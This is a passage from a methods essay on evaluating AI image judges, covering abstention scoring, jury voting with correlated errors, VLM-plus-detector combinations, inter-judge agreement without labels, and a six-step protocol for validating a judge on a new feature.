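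The effect of abstention is even harder to determine. For gender and race, "unspecified" counted as an error, so a judge couldn't raise its accuracy by abstaining. Yet LLaMA-4's accuracy on gender rose from 45% to 99% when it was allowed to answer "unspecified". Something else must have changed, perhaps the format of the answers. The study has no result for GPT-4.1 without that option, and it compares reduced versions run on Gemini 2.5 Pro with a full version run on the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also never removes the evidence rule alone, so that rule's contribution is unknown. The written evidence doesn't count toward the score, unlike GenOlympiad's boxes.

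For religion, the researchers excluded "unspecified" answers from the score. A judge that answers only 40 of 100 questions and gets 36 right then scores 90%, so accuracy should be reported with coverage, the share of questions answered. For disability, they counted "unspecified" as "no disability". In their own set of 469 generated images, 87.2% had no disability label. If the same scoring rule applied to that set, a program that always answered "unspecified" would have beaten Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 79.5%.

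The labels for those images came from the prompts, and nobody checked them against the pictures. If the generator failed to draw a requested wheelchair, a judge that correctly saw none would be marked wrong. The results therefore mix the generator's errors with the judge's, which an evaluation of a judge has to keep separate.

Letting a judge abstain is useful when an object is hidden or outside the frame, such as a mug behind a kettle, provided the judge reports "not visible" separately from "absent". Al Sahili and colleagues suggest giving every image to a cheap judge first and passing its abstentions to a stronger one. This saves money only if the cheap judge abstains when it would otherwise be wrong. Testing it on a labelled sample can show whether it does.

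### Juries of several judges

The simplest form of voting is to ask one judge the same question several times. This removes only errors that vary between runs. On GenOlympiad's easy questions, taking the majority of three answers raised agreement with people from 94.7% to 95.3%, but required three times as many model calls. *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on images of charts, tried up to nine votes. Voting helped some proprietary models, but it didn't reliably stop open models from being too lenient or missing errors.

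Votes from different models help more if the models make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how different the mistakes of nine language models from seven families really are. The models judged how one sentence relates to another, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a jury is worth depends on φ, the average correlation between two judges' errors:

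Effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

The jury of nine judges, with a correlation (φ) of 0.391, was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

On 1,000 items, the majority vote of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the votes by accuracy and other statistical methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the jury's actual accuracy and that expected from independent judges. People disagreed on many of the items, so some of the shared "errors"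 may be reasonable minority readings. The results concern text, and the errors of image judges could overlap more or less.

Combining different kinds of judge is more promising. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* paired a VLM with an object detector and counted an image as correct only if both accepted it. People labelled two images for each prompt, one from a trained generator and one that another VLM had picked as the best of 16 attempts by a base generator.

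| Judge | Correct images accepted, base / trained | Wrong images accepted, base / trained | Trained generator's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 5.5 points |
| VLM | 95.0% / 95.0% | 34.7% / 18.8% | −0.5 points |
| Detector | 78.9% / 89.7% | 13.6% / 9.4% | 10.8 points |
| Both must accept | 77.9% / 87.4% | 11.0% / 7.3% | 10.1 points |

Requiring both the VLM and the detector to accept an image cut the number of incorrect base-generator images accepted by two thirds compared with the VLM alone, but it also rejected many more correct images. The two judges' errors overlapped even though the judges were so different. If the errors had been independent, only 4.7% of the incorrect base images would have passed both. Like the detector alone, the pair rejected more correct images from the base generator than from the trained one, so it measured a lead for the trained generator nearly twice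 as large as the one people saw. Adding more VLMs would probably have done little, since two others accepted 32.2% and 33.1% of the same incorrect base images, close to the first VLM's 34.7%.

Requiring every judge to accept an image lets fewer bad images through but rejects more good ones, and requiring only one acceptance does the opposite. A jury can therefore make the threshold stricter or looser without getting any better at separating good images from bad ones. In WFM-Eval, for example, pooling verdicts did not make up for the judges' poor performance on robot videos.

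### Agreement between judges without labels

Some researchers use a jury because they have no human labels. For this reason, Ruck and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge weather edits to driving scenes. Cohen's kappa was 0.69 between Claude and GPT-4o, 0.45 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.37 between Claude and Gemini.

These values give a minimum for the judges' errors. Claude accepted 75.9% of the edited images and Gemini 43.8%, which, with a kappa of 0.37, implies that they disagreed on about a third of the images. One of them was wrong each time they disagreed, so their error rates must add up to at least a third. The values don't give a maximum, because two judges with a kappa of 1 could be wrong about the same images.

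The acceptance rates and kappas also suggest why the judges disagreed. If both cover the same images, fewer than 1% of the images were rejected by Claude but accepted by Gemini, and in nearly all the disagreements Claude accepted an image that Gemini rejected. The two seem to have ranked the images similarly but applied different thresholds for acceptance. A low kappa alone can't distinguish this from random disagreement.

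Ruck and colleagues also showed the judges real photographs of bad weather. Gemini accepted 99.4% of them, more than the other judges did, so it wasn't strict with all images. It may have detected flaws in the edits that the others missed, or it may have been biased against edited images, and only human labels could show which. The jury accepted 91.7% of the real snow photographs and 92.5% of the snow scenes from two editing models, possibly because the artificial snow was heavier. Ruck and colleagues advise using the scores to rank editing methods, not as absolute measures of realism.

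### Validating a judge on a new feature

Each of these methods still needs a test on the feature in question. For a developer who wants to count red mugs in generated kitchens, a sound test has six steps:

1. **Write the rule.** It should cover borderline cases, such as a mug that is half hidden or partly orange, and say when to answer "not visible". The raters and the judge should follow the same rule. A quick trial on real photographs can expose features that the judge can't recognise at all. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* kept an everyday object only if both of its judges found it in at least 80% of real photographs of that object. Six of its 70 candidates failed this test. The study also found that its judges counted reliably up to five but not to six or seven, so it left larger counts out of its prompts.

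2. **Label a sample with enough positives and negatives.** The images should come from every generator that the judge will score, as when Zhang and colleagues sampled evenly from all nine of theirs. Several people should label each image without knowing which generator made it, as in the study by Zheng and colleagues. With 100 images that contain a mug, a recall of 90% has a margin of about 6 points, and with 50 the margin is about 8. If only 5% of frames contain one, a random sample needs about 2,000 frames to supply 100. Prompts that ask for a mug supply them faster. Taking only images in which the judge reported a mug would hide its misses.

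3. **Split the labelled images into two parts.** All frames from one video, and all images from one prompt, belong in the same part, or the second part will contain near copies of the first. The developer uses the first part to choose the judge, the wording, the threshold and any of the methods above. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* tuned its detector's thresholds on 240 labelled images and fixed them in a written plan before generating any test images.

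4. **Measure once on the second part.** If the result is disappointing and the developer changes the wording, the second part has become tuning data, and the next measurement needs new labels.

5. **Report recall, specificity and precision for each type of feature and each generator.** If the sample contains extra positives, precision has to be recalculated for the prevalence expected in use. Separate figures matter because an average can hide a serious bias. On prompts that specified colours, the detector in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* accepted 81.8% of the trained generator's correct images but only 60.7% of the base generator's. On other prompts the difference was about 5 points. The same error rates can also correct the generators' scores statistically.

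6. **Repeat the test when something changes.** A new generator needs new labelled images, as does an old one after training on the judge's verdicts. For a new version of the judge, a new wording or a different frame layout, the developer can reuse the old labels, as long as nobody has tuned the new setup on them. Running a proprietary judge on the same labelled images at regular intervals can also reveal changes that its provider hasn't announced.
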